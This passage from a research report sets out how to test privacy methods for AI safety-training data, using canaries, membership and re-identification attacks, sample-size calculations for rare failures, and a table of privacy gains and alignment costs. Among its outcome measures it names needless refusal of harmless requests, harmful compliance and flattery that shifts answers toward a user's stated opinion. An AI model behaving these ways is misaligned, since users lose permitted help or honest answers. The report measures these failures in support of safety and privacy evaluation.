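Synthetic questions can also make a detector look worse. According to *NodeSyn*, one safety classifier labeled 13.7% of human-written self-harm questions as safe, but 56.4% of the paper's most developed synthetic ones.

### A joint test for safety data

To run a joint test, a developer first divides users, not conversations, into a training group and a test group. Otherwise Ruth could appear in both, and the test would reward a model for remembering her. The developer then plants canaries in the training group's conversations and trains matched copies of one model on five versions of the data:

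- the raw conversations
- redacted conversations
- conversations after privacy-aware rewriting
- the raw conversations again, but with DP-SGD
- fully synthetic conversations written without the logs

The developer should plant the canaries before redaction or rewriting, as Zhao and colleagues did, so that the test covers the whole process. Testing an untrained copy shows what the model could already do. Each version should have the same number of examples. The developer should also put the same effort into tuning each method and repeat the training with several random seeds.

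The same reviewers or the same model should write the desired answers for all five versions. Gao and Yang's results changed far more with the model that wrote the answers than with the amount of noise, so using different writers across versions could hide the effect of the privacy method.

Inside a restricted system, all the models then respond to the same real conversations from the test group. The table shows what the developer should measure.

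| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Share of harmful requests that the model helps with |
| Needless refusal | Share of harmless requests that it refuses, including some that resemble attacks |
| Flattery | How often its answer changes to match an opinion the user has stated |
| Crisis handling | Whether it notices the danger, asks about it and gives correct information about help |
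| Rare failures | Confirmed cases of each kind in a large random sample |

Harmful compliance and needless refusal need separate measures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose answers became less harmful during training even as it complied with more requests. Counting only refusals would have made the model seem to be getting less safe.

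The canaries should include several kinds of secret. A phone number tests redaction, an invented illness tests privacy-aware rewriting, and an ordinary combination of a job, a town and an excuse tests whether a method protects someone like Ruth. Some should appear in users' messages and others in the answers. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* found clear signs of memorisation under weak DP with specially designed canaries but not with standard ones, so the result of an audit can depend on how its canaries are designed.

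The developer should test for each secret both by having the model continue the text and by asking it a question. Across the methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, the results of the two probes mostly agreed. But when verbatim perplexity was below 100, where leakage is worst, their correlation was only 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for gpt-oss.

Canaries can't replace tests on users' own words, so the developer should also run membership attacks on the real training conversations and report the results for the most exposed people along with the average. *Phantoms and Disclosures* found that adding canaries raised a membership attack's score only from 0.533 to 0.549 on one dataset and hardly changed it on another. It also found no significant leakage in text from a generator trained with DP-SGD.

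In the re-identification test, attackers with web search try to name the writers of the redacted and rewritten conversations. A second group of attackers gets facts an acquaintance might know, such as who called in sick on a certain night. The conversations should come only from volunteers, since some attacks may succeed.

Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how much leakage and how much loss of safety it will accept. It can then discard the methods that exceed either limit and choose among the rest. With a single combined score, a method that exposed a patient's illness could still score well because it made the model more helpful.

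### How many conversations a rare failure requires

Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies, or 3 in 100,000. They assumed that they would notice any kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in the audit sample.

With N replies and a failure rate p, the expected number of cases is λ = Np. The chance of seeing fewer than ten is very nearly

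P(fewer than 10) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

With 333,000 replies, the expected number of cases (λ) is 10, but the chance of seeing at least ten is only 54%. Raising that chance to 95% requires λ = 15.7. Williams and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds of failure, so they allowed 0.5% for each. That requires λ = 20, or about 667,000 replies. Their sample of about 700,000 could therefore detect rates down to 20/700,000, or 0.00286%.

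| Aim, for a failure rate of 0.003% | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one case | 100,000 |
| 95% chance of seeing at least ten | 524,000 |
| 99.5% chance of seeing at least ten | 667,000 |
| 80% chance of telling it apart from a rate of 0.006% | 785,000 from each model |

The last row matters most for a joint test because the developer wants to know whether a privacy method has made a failure more common. To detect even a doubling of the failure rate at the usual 5% significance threshold, the developer needs about 785,000 replies from each model, or 3.9 million from all five. A test with 500 prompts, like the one in *PrivMedChat*, has a 1.5% chance of producing even one such failure.

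These figures assume that the grader catches every case. If it catches 80%, the number of replies rises from 667,000 to 833,000. As with donated histories, the replies should come from many people.

The developer can reduce the grading work by starting with the riskiest conversations. Suppose a classifier picks out 1% of the conversations, containing 80% of the failures. The failure rate among them is then 0.24%, and about 8,300 replies from each model give a 99.5% chance of seeing at least ten failures. But the classifier has to search about 833,000 stored conversations to find those 8,300, so the method doesn't reduce the number of people whose conversations the developer must keep. It also misses the failures in the other 99%, which may include kinds nobody expected.

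### Privacy gains and alignment costs

The table summarizes the evidence on each method. "Safety" marks a result measured on a safety outcome or, in the privacy column, a leakage test on safety-training data. "Other tasks" marks a result measured elsewhere, and "inferred" marks a conclusion that nobody has tested directly. Exposure figures are for Qwen, which has an exposure of 12.22 after direct training.

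| Method | Privacy gain | Alignment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and volunteer data | Keeps the text of people who refuse out of training (inferred) | Less accurate forecasts of misbehaviour from WildChat, though its age may be part of the reason (safety) |
| Redaction | Almost none for secrets that aren't identifiers, with exposure of 12.16 (other tasks) | Between 4.7 points lost and 1.1 gained on an extremism classifier (safety) |
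| Rewriting | Exposure falls to 6.86 with a strong rewriter (other tasks) | 16 of 200 harmful posts no longer counted as harmful (safety); effect on training unknown, but hints may disappear (inferred) |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | Exposure falls to 2.21, but 5 of 100 secrets still rank first (other tasks) | Small loss in predicting medical records (other tasks); may replace rare warning signs (inferred) |
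| Goldfish | Exposure falls only to 10.38 (other tasks) | Small loss in predicting medical records (other tasks); effect on safety training unknown, probably small (inferred) |
| DP-SGD | Exposure of 1.74, close to no training, plus a formal guarantee (other tasks) | Less damage to existing safeguards than ordinary fine-tuning (safety); more false statements (other tasks); weaker learning from rare failures (inferred) |
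| Private synthetic preference data | Membership attack close to guessing (other tasks) | Noise costs about one point of win rate on a mixed test of helpfulness and harmlessness (other tasks); unusual prompts missing (inferred) |
| Training the model to withhold identifiers | No gain for harmlessness examples with the most privacy pairs (safety) | Slightly less preference for harmless answers in one small model, no steady loss in another (safety) |
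| Fully synthetic data, no logs | No user's log to reveal (inferred) | Good classifiers on public tests, but some detectors fail on human-written attacks (safety); unknown failures missing (inferred) |
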